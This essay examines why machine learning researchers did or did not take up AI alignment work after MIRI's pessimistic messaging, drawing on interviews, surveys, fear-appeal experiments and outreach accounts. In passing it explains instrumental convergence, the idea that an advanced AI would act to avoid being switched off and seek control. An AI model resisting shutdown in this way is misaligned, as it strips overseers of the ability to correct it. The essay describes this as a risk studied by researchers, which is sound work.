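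In a comment on the April post, a reader who had been reduced to tears by the idea of doom guessed that 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers who dealt with it daily were badly hurt by it. The reader admitted to knowing little about their states of mind. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of scientists who protest against inaction on climate change, gave a more informative reply. The group had found that members were becoming too depressed to act, and that this was turning into a primary threat to its work. It responded with task forces, events and training, and asked members which activities they could keep up for another decade. According to this member, burnout fell, and optimism turned out to be neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that leads to action.

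If that is right, an organisation can stay pessimistic and still help people cope. But the people it helped had already joined, and the help came from their colleagues. An ML researcher reading alone about the end of the world doesn't have that support, and may have nobody in her department to talk to about it.

Yoshua Bengio has described a different kind of pain, which comes from a researcher's own part in creating the danger. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he explained why he had taken so long to act. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI before it was published and understood its arguments intellectually, but he hadn't absorbed what they meant for him and his career. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent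 to be a threat, and that it was hard to design safety measures for machines nobody could yet describe. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued with his own research.

ChatGPT gradually changed Yoshua Bengio's mind. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then seemed clearly better at reasoning, and he had been working for two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. By August 2023 he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had believed was good might be catastrophic. TIME's profile of him reported that he had needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

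Bengio uses this experience to explain how his colleagues behave more generally. He says people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and this gives them the energy to go on. A researcher who accepts that AI may cause a catastrophe has to question both beliefs, so people naturally brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He adds that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion, which nobody can do with machines more capable than people.

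Hopelessness plays little part in Bengio's account. A researcher could feel as guilty about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe as about a 99 percent one, so a milder estimate wouldn't necessarily make the subject easier to face. Near-certainty could still make matters worse, because a researcher who hears that her work is dangerous can't take comfort in helping to make it safe if she also hears that nobody can. She may then be able to keep thinking well of herself only by rejecting the message.

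Bengio also writes that expressing "certainty of upcoming doom" is incompatible with open-mindedness, as is ridiculing the danger as science fiction. As an alternative, he gives the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required. Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10 percent chance that a nuclear chain reaction would work, while Szilard, who didn't need a 99 percent estimate to act, thought it conservative to assume that it would work and take precautions.

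Bengio's reflections deserve attention because he is one of the most distinguished machine learning researchers and was describing a resistance he had felt himself. But they rest on introspection, and he can't know whether colleagues who disagree with him are avoiding pain or find the arguments weak. Those colleagues could just as fairly say that worried researchers are attached to their worries, and Bengio admits that biases probably affect his own thinking too. His discomfort also didn't keep him away for good, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does technical research on safer AI.

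### When the remedy is to halt AI

MIRI's current request gives researchers another reason not to work on alignment. Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aims to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believes nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. An ML researcher who agrees can sign statements, speak to politicians or refuse to work on the most advanced models. None of these requires designing a training method or running an experiment, and other people may be better at campaigning.

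MIRI had the same difficulty with its own employees. A supporter who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether the staff could adapt to policy and outreach, since MIRI had probably hired many of them for their technical knowledge and their "optimism about solving alignment". If MIRI's own staff might not fit its new programme, a machine learning professor has even less reason to think MIRI needs her.

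In 2022, before the change of strategy, the position was less clear. A commenter on the April post asked what other alignment researchers should conclude if Yudkowsky thought that most approaches besides MIRI's would fail too. The commenter presumed that they shouldn't all give up or all join MIRI, and said that the lack of an answer had left some people feeling "hung out to dry".

In reply, someone quoted a chat from the previous November in which Yudkowsky was asked how he would redeploy the researchers within reach. His first answer was "I don't know." He had a few ideas to try in ML, but they would need large closed projects staffed by trustworthy people, and he wanted to work on projects whose results nobody would publish. This is technical work for ML researchers, but it is unattractive to most academics, who need publications to get jobs, grants and students.

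The same reply then made much more encouraging recommendations, including helping the field of ML understand the situation, trying new approaches to alignment, and building teams that are very good at running ML experiments so that they are ready if an opportunity appears. It called the difficulty of understanding current models the biggest obstacle and said that work on this seemed to be "where most of the action is". It also expressed considerable support for more people attempting alignment even if they expected to fail, though it allowed that Yudkowsky might disagree. So in April 2022 a researcher could find useful technical work suggested in MIRI's part of the debate, but only far down a thread of more than 500 comments.

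Calling for a halt doesn't rule out technical work today, either. Duleba lists "technical governance research" among MIRI's priorities, which includes how governments could check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. A specialist in large training runs would know a lot about that. A halt would also be more useful if researchers spent the extra time on alignment. And a person can do both, as Bengio did when he signed the 2023 letter calling for more care with systems beyond GPT-4 and then went on to technical safety research.

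The halt is therefore a weaker deterrent than it first appears, at least for someone who looks into the details. It probably has more effect on what people think the worried camp does. An ML researcher who associates alignment with campaigns to shut down her industry may never learn that there are experiments to run.

### Experiments on fear and hopelessness

Psychologists have studied whether frightening messages change behaviour, mostly health behaviour. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average person who saw the message ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear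 appeals backfired.

Fear-based messages had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they included a statement that the recommended action worked or that the audience could carry it out, and 0.21 when they didn't. Fear alone still helped, which counts against the idea that alarming people generally makes them give up.

But leaving out a remedy is different from denying that one exists. Smokers who read a leaflet about lung cancer that doesn't explain how to stop smoking can still assume that stopping would help. The April post says that survival is unattainable and that leading researchers' plans will fail. Few health campaigns tell their audience anything similar, so the figure of 0.21 may be too high for the post. *AGI Ruin* has the same problem. A message that paired a frightening estimate with a list of open research questions would be closer to the campaigns that achieved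 0.43.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because the threat is global and one person's contribution is small. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of some news reports. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants checked pages of numbers, and each page they completed paid for a real tree.

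The gloomy message raised sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. It did not make people work harder, and participants who had read it planted fewer trees. One would expect roughly this pattern if near-certain doom estimates led researchers to talk about alignment but not to work on it. Of the three senses of engagement, attention and perhaps signatures could then increase, but not research.

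But gloom may not have caused the drop in effort. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting and several reduced it, including some that weren't gloomy, so participants may have been tired or short of time by then. Checking numbers for a few minutes is also very different from choosing a research career. People have no reason to do a dull task except its result, but a researcher may enjoy an alignment problem even if she doubts that solving it will save anyone.

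Newer experiments have used messages about AI itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, so people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. But the study didn't compare a hopeful message with a hopeless one, and it measured opinions rather than effort.

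All of these experiments sampled the general public or, in the health studies, patients and students whom researchers could recruit. Most ML researchers know more about AI than those participants knew about the threats they read about, and they can contribute to alignment in ways the participants couldn't. A sentence about what they could do might therefore matter more to them, or they might ignore it and judge the technical prospects for themselves. A direct test would give ML researchers the same account of the danger with either a 50 or a 99 percent estimate of doom, and with or without a list of tractable problems. It would then record how many opened the problems, asked for funding or were still working on one a year later.

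## What machine learning researchers knew and believed

ML researchers could only judge MIRI's pessimism, or be discouraged by it, if they had heard it, and many may not have. On this view, most never came across the "Death with Dignity" post or the doom estimates, and they stayed out of alignment for ordinary reasons, such as having other research to do or not knowing what people in the field work on. If so, a more hopeful post from Yudkowsky in April 2022 would have made little difference to them.

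No known survey of machine learning researchers asked about the post. The view can still be tested indirectly by looking at how much researchers knew about alignment, why they weren't working on it, and what they thought of the danger.

### Interviews from just before the post

Vael Gates, who studies how AI researchers think about risk, interviewed 97 of them in February and early March 2022. Yudkowsky published his post on April 1, so they could not have been reacting to it. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest ML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Their median age was about 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors, so the interviews are better evidence about early-career researchers than about the senior researchers whose support matters most for alignment.

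Of the machine learning researchers Gates spoke to, 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. More senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety, and more than half of them rejected the basic argument for worrying about alignment when Gates presented it.

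The argument was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who gave an opinion, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Gates also argued that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and 55 of 91 people accepted this. The standard for counting was lenient, since a single expression of agreement was enough. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid.

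Some sceptics thought researchers would solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch faults before anyone released a system. Others thought designers would simply choose a better objective, or that alignment didn't have to be perfect. Some pointed out that people aren't perfectly aligned with each other either. Seventeen interviewees considered deliberate misuse a bigger problem, and 22 percent thought humanity would never develop advanced AI.

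A few of these people may have read Yudkowsky's earlier writing, but their objections don't suggest that he had depressed them. They mostly thought the problem was easy, distant or no worse than other problems. That view is a reason to ignore alignment, but it is almost the opposite of hopelessness, and a less gloomy tone wouldn't change it.

### Why few of them planned to work on alignment

Gates discussed working on alignment with 55 of the interviewees. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three were already doing such work. Almost all of the thirteen said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to switch. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, weren't at the forefront of such research, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. The commonly reported reasons did not include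 the belief that humanity was doomed whatever they did.

The true level of interest was probably lower than 13 in 55. Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI impossible, to avoid frustrating them. But the reasons are still informative, because they come from the people most open to persuasion. They lacked a technical problem that suited their skills, and neither the post nor *AGI Ruin* offered one.

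At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask how the conversation had affected them, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51 percent) said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and some people may have overstated the effects out of politeness to someone they had met. The follow-up came almost four months after the post and eight weeks after *AGI Ruin*, so some respondents could have read either one by then.

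Changes in belief and changes in work didn't go together. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with about 60 percent of the other 35. But nine of the 47 had done something new in their work, compared with three of the 35. None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research reported doing anything new, and the 12 people who did had either said no to such research or not answered that question. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat expressed interest as a sign that someone will do the research.

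### Familiarity with MIRI's ideas

Field later surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in ML, most of them academics, and published the results in January 2025. They were about 10 percent of the 1,090 people he had written to. He asked how well they knew several terms, including two closely associated with Yudkowsky's circle.

"Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. For example, a system told to cure a disease and a system told to win at chess would both do worse if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful system could harm people whatever its goal is largely based on this idea. "Coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky devised in MIRI's early years, is the proposal that AI should pursue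 what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect.

Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. In the table, the share who knew a little is 100 minus his other two figures.

| Term | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
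| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That was the share who knew it well or fairly well. In all, 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it was higher still if any of the remaining 63 percent knew the name. The paper's discussion makes the same mistake about coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8 percent as the share who had heard of it.

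Even with the correction, most of these experts were barely familiar with two of the best-known ideas from people around MIRI. Among academics, the shares were slightly higher, at 70 and 80 percent. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who knew the safety terms better than the others, so ML researchers alone would have scored lower than the table suggests.

But some of the unfamiliarity is ordinary, since researchers often know little about specialities other than their own. Forty-three percent of the same respondents knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41 percent were as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a well-known kind of statistical model. Scalable oversight, which comes from researchers at AI companies and has little to do with MIRI, was almost as unfamiliar as instrumental convergence.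 ML researchers seem to have had little contact with alignment research of any kind, which is hard to explain as a reaction against MIRI in particular.

The word "alignment" had spread much further. Two thirds of Field's sample knew at least a little about the alignment problem, whereas only 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. The samples differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but one would expect an increase after ChatGPT.

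### Concern about the danger

Most respondents to Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed with the idea it names, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

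However, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks, since 77 percent agreed with the first view and 43 percent with the second. Someone with both views might well support safety work but dislike a claim that survival is unattainable.

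Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from real disagreement with it, but his evidence is fairly weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem had almost no relation to people's views. The cause may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample, who were both worried and well informed, would produce some correlation by themselves. When Field gave respondents a short text about AI, their opinions hardly changed.

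A much larger survey in June and July 2024 instead used an open question, asking people who had recently published AI papers what one thing about AI worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses. Of those who answered the question, 3.4 percent named existential risk, compared with 5.1 percent who named hype and 10.6 percent who named malicious use, the most common answer. Overall, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

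Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts these answers with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She read and classified thousands of the responses herself, and concluded that researchers' concerns were far more immediate and varied than talk of extinction suggests. But she also reports that another 4.0 percent named alignment or control, and she thinks the language of existential risk has spread beyond its original niche. Answers about existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together make up at most 12 percent of the total.

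Researchers could name only one concern, so their answers show only what they put first. A person who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction might still name disinformation, because it is already happening. The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4.3 percent of the people they invited, and the 7.6 percent rate they report includes everyone who started the survey.

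### Researchers' own estimates

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, ran in May and June 2022, just after the post. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war. The news site Improve the News overstated this result by reporting in a headline that 36 percent of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 2 percent chance could call it plausible without being particularly afraid of it.

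AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that studies the future of AI, asked researchers in the summer of 2022 for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. It repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who answered the same question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

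The wording of the question had only a modest effect. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions asked in 2023 produced a median of 5 percent, and the other produced 10 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Critics think the survey encourages high answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied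 researchers' opinions are. If many sceptics like Dietterich declined, the typical researcher's estimate is below 5 percent, and the estimates of MIRI's leaders are even further from it.

Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members surveyed before a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. That was ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had improved a great deal.

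Opinion among researchers may also have moved since 2023. The newest evidence, from November 2026, is a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which suggests that support for one of MIRI's aims is no longer unusual. But the result can't be converted into a p(doom), because a researcher could want a slowdown because of a 10 percent risk, or because of job losses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), from the same month, asked 241 language models for their estimates and still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

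### The distance from the median to 95 percent

Because the mean answer in 2023 was 16.2 percent, at most about 17 percent of the 1,321 respondents (some 225 people) could have come close to MIRI's figures by answering 95 percent or more, and only if everyone else had answered zero. The true share must be smaller, because the median was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents answered above zero. The median also means that at least half answered 5 percent or less.

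The gap is easier to judge in odds. An estimate of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, which are 361 times as high. In Yudkowsky's measure, this is a difference of about 8.5 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. The table compares several estimates with the researchers' median.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Bits above the ML median |
|---|---|---|
| Median ML researcher, 2023 | 5% | 0 |
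| Mean of ML researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | 1.9 |
| Medians of alignment specialists, 2021 | 20–30% | 2.2–3.0 |
| Even odds | 50% | 4.2 |
| Soares's lower bound | 95% | 8.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | 11.9 |

By this measure, the typical alignment specialist in Bensinger's 2021 survey was closer to the typical ML researcher than to either of MIRI's leaders. An ML researcher who thinks all her potential colleagues in alignment share Yudkowsky's outlook would be badly mistaken.

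The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because AI Impacts asked for an overall probability, while Soares's figure apparently assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher who accepts his 95 percent, but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence with anything like present methods, would put the risk from this route at just under 5 percent.

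Doubts of this kind were common. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents agreed that existing ML methods could produce artificial general intelligence. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, mentioned by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Some researchers therefore disagreed with MIRI mainly about what present methods could achieve, and many of them would have had to reconsider as AI improved, whatever they thought of Yudkowsky.

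*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual researchers' estimates of the probability of doom, ranging from less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent in 2026. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, also in 2026, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are a poor guide to what the profession believes, because people with striking opinions are more likely to be quoted.

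### Whether the message reached the people who mattered

The evidence fits the view that most ML researchers had little contact with MIRI's arguments and had other reasons for not engaging with them. It is strongest for early 2022, when more than half of Gates's interviewees hadn't heard of alignment. It is weaker for the following years because Field asked about technical terms, and a researcher who has never heard of coherent extrapolated volition may still know that Yudkowsky expects everyone to die.

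Many researchers had certainly met some version of the doom story, often one that owed more to films. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humanity "like many movies". A respondent in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about how people use much less intelligent systems. Neither mentioned MIRI, and someone who already finds the subject silly may not distinguish Yudkowsky's argument from a film plot.

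A small readership could also have mattered if it included the researchers most likely to take up alignment work. Among the interviewees Gates asked about such work, 37 percent of those who had heard of AI safety were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 10 percent of those who hadn't. People who follow AI safety are also more likely to have come across the post.

Suppose 240 out of every 1,000 ML researchers are potentially interested in alignment, about the proportion Gates found, and 100 of the 1,000 read the post. If the readers are a random sample, the post reaches about 24 of the 240 potential recruits, or a tenth. If all 100 readers come from the interested group, it reaches about 42 percent. A survey that found 10 percent of researchers had read the post would fit either case, so it would also need a question about whether the readers had been considering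 alignment work beforehand.

A survey today would have trouble recovering what machine learning researchers knew and believed when Yudkowsky's post appeared. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that a warning from Anthropic had made p(doom) a subject of general news in September 2026. Few ML researchers can have missed it. Those for whom this was the first serious prediction of extinction heard it from a leading AI company, and may never have associated it with MIRI. Researchers who had heard such predictions earlier would have to remember, more than four years later, whether they had read the post or only heard about it.

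## How machine learning researchers react to alarm

Many ML researchers in 2022 knew little about alignment, so their opinion of it could depend heavily on who explained it and how. The evidence suggests that they preferred technical explanations to warnings about extinction. This evidence consists of a small study of introductory readings, two surveys that compared people's opinions before and after they encountered an argument, and the recollections of people who had tried to interest researchers in AI safety. None of the readings came from MIRI, and none of the studies varied only the stated probability of doom.

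### Ratings of eight introductions to AI safety

Gates and Burns (2022), *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, is the nearest thing to a direct test, and it appeared almost nine months after the "Death with Dignity" post. The study showed eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences in 2021. Each participant went through all eight, which took about three and a half hours in total. They rated each one from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table lists the eight by combined score.

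| Rank | Author | Author's work at the time | Subject | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | ML professor | Ways of thinking about future AI systems | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Postdoctoral researcher | What ML researchers think about AI risk | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Professor of language processing | Why his field should engage with AI safety | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman | ML researcher at OpenAI | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7 |
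| 5 | Stuart Russell | AI professor | A short overview of the problem | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Directions in alignment research | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a funder, Open Philanthropy | How deep learning could produce misaligned systems | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | The argument that AI could disempower humanity | 3 |

Academics and company researchers who worked on AI produced four of the five top-ranked pieces. The other was a talk by Gates about the interviews from early 2022. Participants may have rated it more kindly because Gates was running the survey and paying them.

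In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or "an emphasis on fears". Gates and Burns don't say in their summary how many people made each complaint.

The lowest-rated item was fairly restrained, although these comments suggest that alarm caused the low scores. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith says that creating agents far more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". He then works calmly through six premises, from when such systems will become possible to whether their failures would disempower humanity, and invites listeners to question them. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and he later raised this to more than 10 percent.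 The typical ML researcher gives a similar figure, so a reaction against near-certain doom can't explain why his presentation was rated lowest.

His style may explain it better. He illustrates the power of intelligence with pictures of Tokyo and a man on the moon. He uses evolution to show why it is hard to give a system a particular goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people use condoms. A reader hoping for experiments on neural networks would find little of use in these examples.

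The study can't separate the effect of tone from that of author or content, because all three varied together and participants could see the authors' names. Everyone also read the material in the same order, reaching Carlsmith's argument after only about an hour. One commenter pointed out that people new to the subject might react differently to Carlsmith depending on whether they read him first or last, and that this could affect how they rated everyone else. Randomizing the order for each participant would have dealt with that problem, and putting different names on the same texts would have shown how much reputation mattered.

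Small differences in score also mean little with so few participants. When participants rated how much they liked each item, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would arise about 29 percent of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally.

That calculation treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the same people gave both. A paired test, which compares each person's two scores, would be more sensitive if people who liked one item also tended to like the other. Even then, the gap would pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if the correlation between the scores exceeded about 0.73. The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is more believable than the order of neighbouring items.

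### Whether mild readings won because they were mild

Another commenter noticed that some of the popular readings put less emphasis on existential risk than those by Cotra and Carlsmith. If ML researchers object mainly to the claim that AI could kill everyone, a text that omits the claim may please them without changing their minds. The commenter added that gentler introductions might attract people who then work on problems with little bearing on extinction. This objection applies especially to the agreement scores, because an essay containing only uncontroversial statements would score very high.

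The scores for informativeness are harder to explain this way. Steinhardt also ranked first for informativeness, and readers probably would not have found his posts so informative if they had only repeated what everyone already believed. Readers agreed with Cotra's essay less than with Schulman's or Russell's pieces but found it about as informative as those two and Christiano's, so they apparently learned something from an argument they doubted.

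Gates's talk also shows that discussing extinction didn't guarantee a low score, at least when the speaker took disagreement seriously. It covered existential risk at length and still came second, perhaps because it reported other ML researchers' objections and its audience could recognise their own doubts.

Gates and Burns didn't ask participants whether any reading had changed their minds or made them want to work on alignment. A text could be unpopular on average and still recruit more people than a popular one, because readers may forget an essay they rated highly by the next day, and someone who gave an essay 3 out of 7 may spend weeks trying to refute it and end up in the field.

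One critic in the comments objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work. The critic said many participants appeared to know the basic ideas but not accept them. Gates replied that the earlier interviews had examined researchers' reasons for disagreeing. Gates also found the disagreement unsurprising, since a self-interested person could rationally keep doing AI research even if the risk were high.

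### Alarm in conversation

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations he had during his master's and PhD, mostly with PhD students. They ranged from short chats beside a poster to invited talks. He found that "most people really dislike alarmist attitudes" and that they took him less seriously if he began with existential risk. Some seemed to think he wanted attention, or that he was using a huge imagined harm to make a tiny probability sound important.

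He did better when he began with a technical problem, for example that nobody can see how a neural network arrives at its output, or that models often fail in situations unlike their training data. He then asked people to imagine much more powerful systems with the same faults. Most listeners were more open than he had expected, and many asked what they could do.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did reach existential risk, but usually only after about half an hour on other topics. He also thought it better, and "clearly more persuasive", to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction but that experts are highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die".

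This is the closest anyone has come to comparing the effects of a moderate claim and a near-certain one on this kind of audience. But it is one person's impression, and he doesn't say how often he tried the blunt version or what happened when he did. He also presumably used his least successful openings more often in the early years, when he was less practised and less senior, and AI was less impressive, so those factors may have caused some of the resistance he attributes to alarm.

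His experience also differs from the ratings for Cotra's essay, which came second to last. Hobbhahn reports that explaining in detail how deep learning could go wrong, as Cotra does, "usually worked well". Both findings could be true, since in conversation he could skip whatever a listener already accepted and answer objections as they came up, which an essay can't do. Or his listeners may have been politer to him than survey participants were to an absent author.

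Professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depended on their current subjects, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. But he had spoken to only a few professors, and some of them were intrigued. When a reader asked which senior academics took him seriously, he said mostly those who expected AI to transform the world soon. A calmer tone might not have persuaded the others, because they disagreed with him about the technology.

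Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research. They feared for their academic careers, because many colleagues didn't regard AI safety as a serious subject. Some preferred to relabel their existing work as AI safety. Hobbhahn had the most success when he suggested work close to what a person already did. For example, a specialist in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, might study how to design better rewards. In a later comment, he wrote that lawmakers and journalists had become much more receptive, but probably fewer than one person in ten meaningfully changed what they did.

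A commenter warned that avoiding the topic of existential risk would leave people confused about what AI safety is. Hobbhahn had often met this confusion, since some academics thought the field was about fairness or self-driving cars. He replied that he only advised against starting with existential risk. His approach still has a drawback, because a researcher who hears only about robustness can easily conclude that her current work already covers the problem.

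A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* had discussed the subject with 30 to 50 faculty members and largely agreed with Hobbhahn. But the commenter had found conservative academics quite responsive to arguments about existential risk, perhaps because they tend to see civilisation as fragile. Left-leaning academics responded better to concerns about bias, unemployment and concentrated power. The commenter taught mostly psychology students and didn't say how many of the faculty worked on ML.

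A later outreach project discussed existential risk openly with ML professionals and got a good response. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose, a nonprofit that has since closed for lack of funding, held one-to-one calls with 311 of them. Its staff introduced existential and catastrophic risks, explained how research directions connected to each person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training. About half of the participants gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78 percent of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41 percent of all participants, assuming the call had no such effect on those who didn't give feedback.

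People who accept such a call are already unusual, since only 2.3 percent of those Arkose contacted responded. The high figure also comes from what people said right after talking to someone who wanted to help them. But it suggests that interested ML professionals can hear about extinction and stay interested when someone also shows them a way to contribute. Hobbhahn's best results came from the same kind of practical suggestion.

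### Whether arguments changed people's beliefs

Field assigned texts at random, so his test of the effect of reading was more direct than Gates and Burns's. He asked his 111 respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, gave each person one of four short passages to read, and asked again. One passage was a summary of the alignment problem by Russell, and another was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, mostly ones other than AI. The fourth, a news article about preventing malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a comparison.

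None of the passages produced a statistically significant change in belief. Readers moved slightly towards concern overall, but this could easily have been chance. They found Russell's passage the most plausible of the four, although it had come only fifth of eight with Gates and Burns's participants. How well a text does depends on which others it is compared with.

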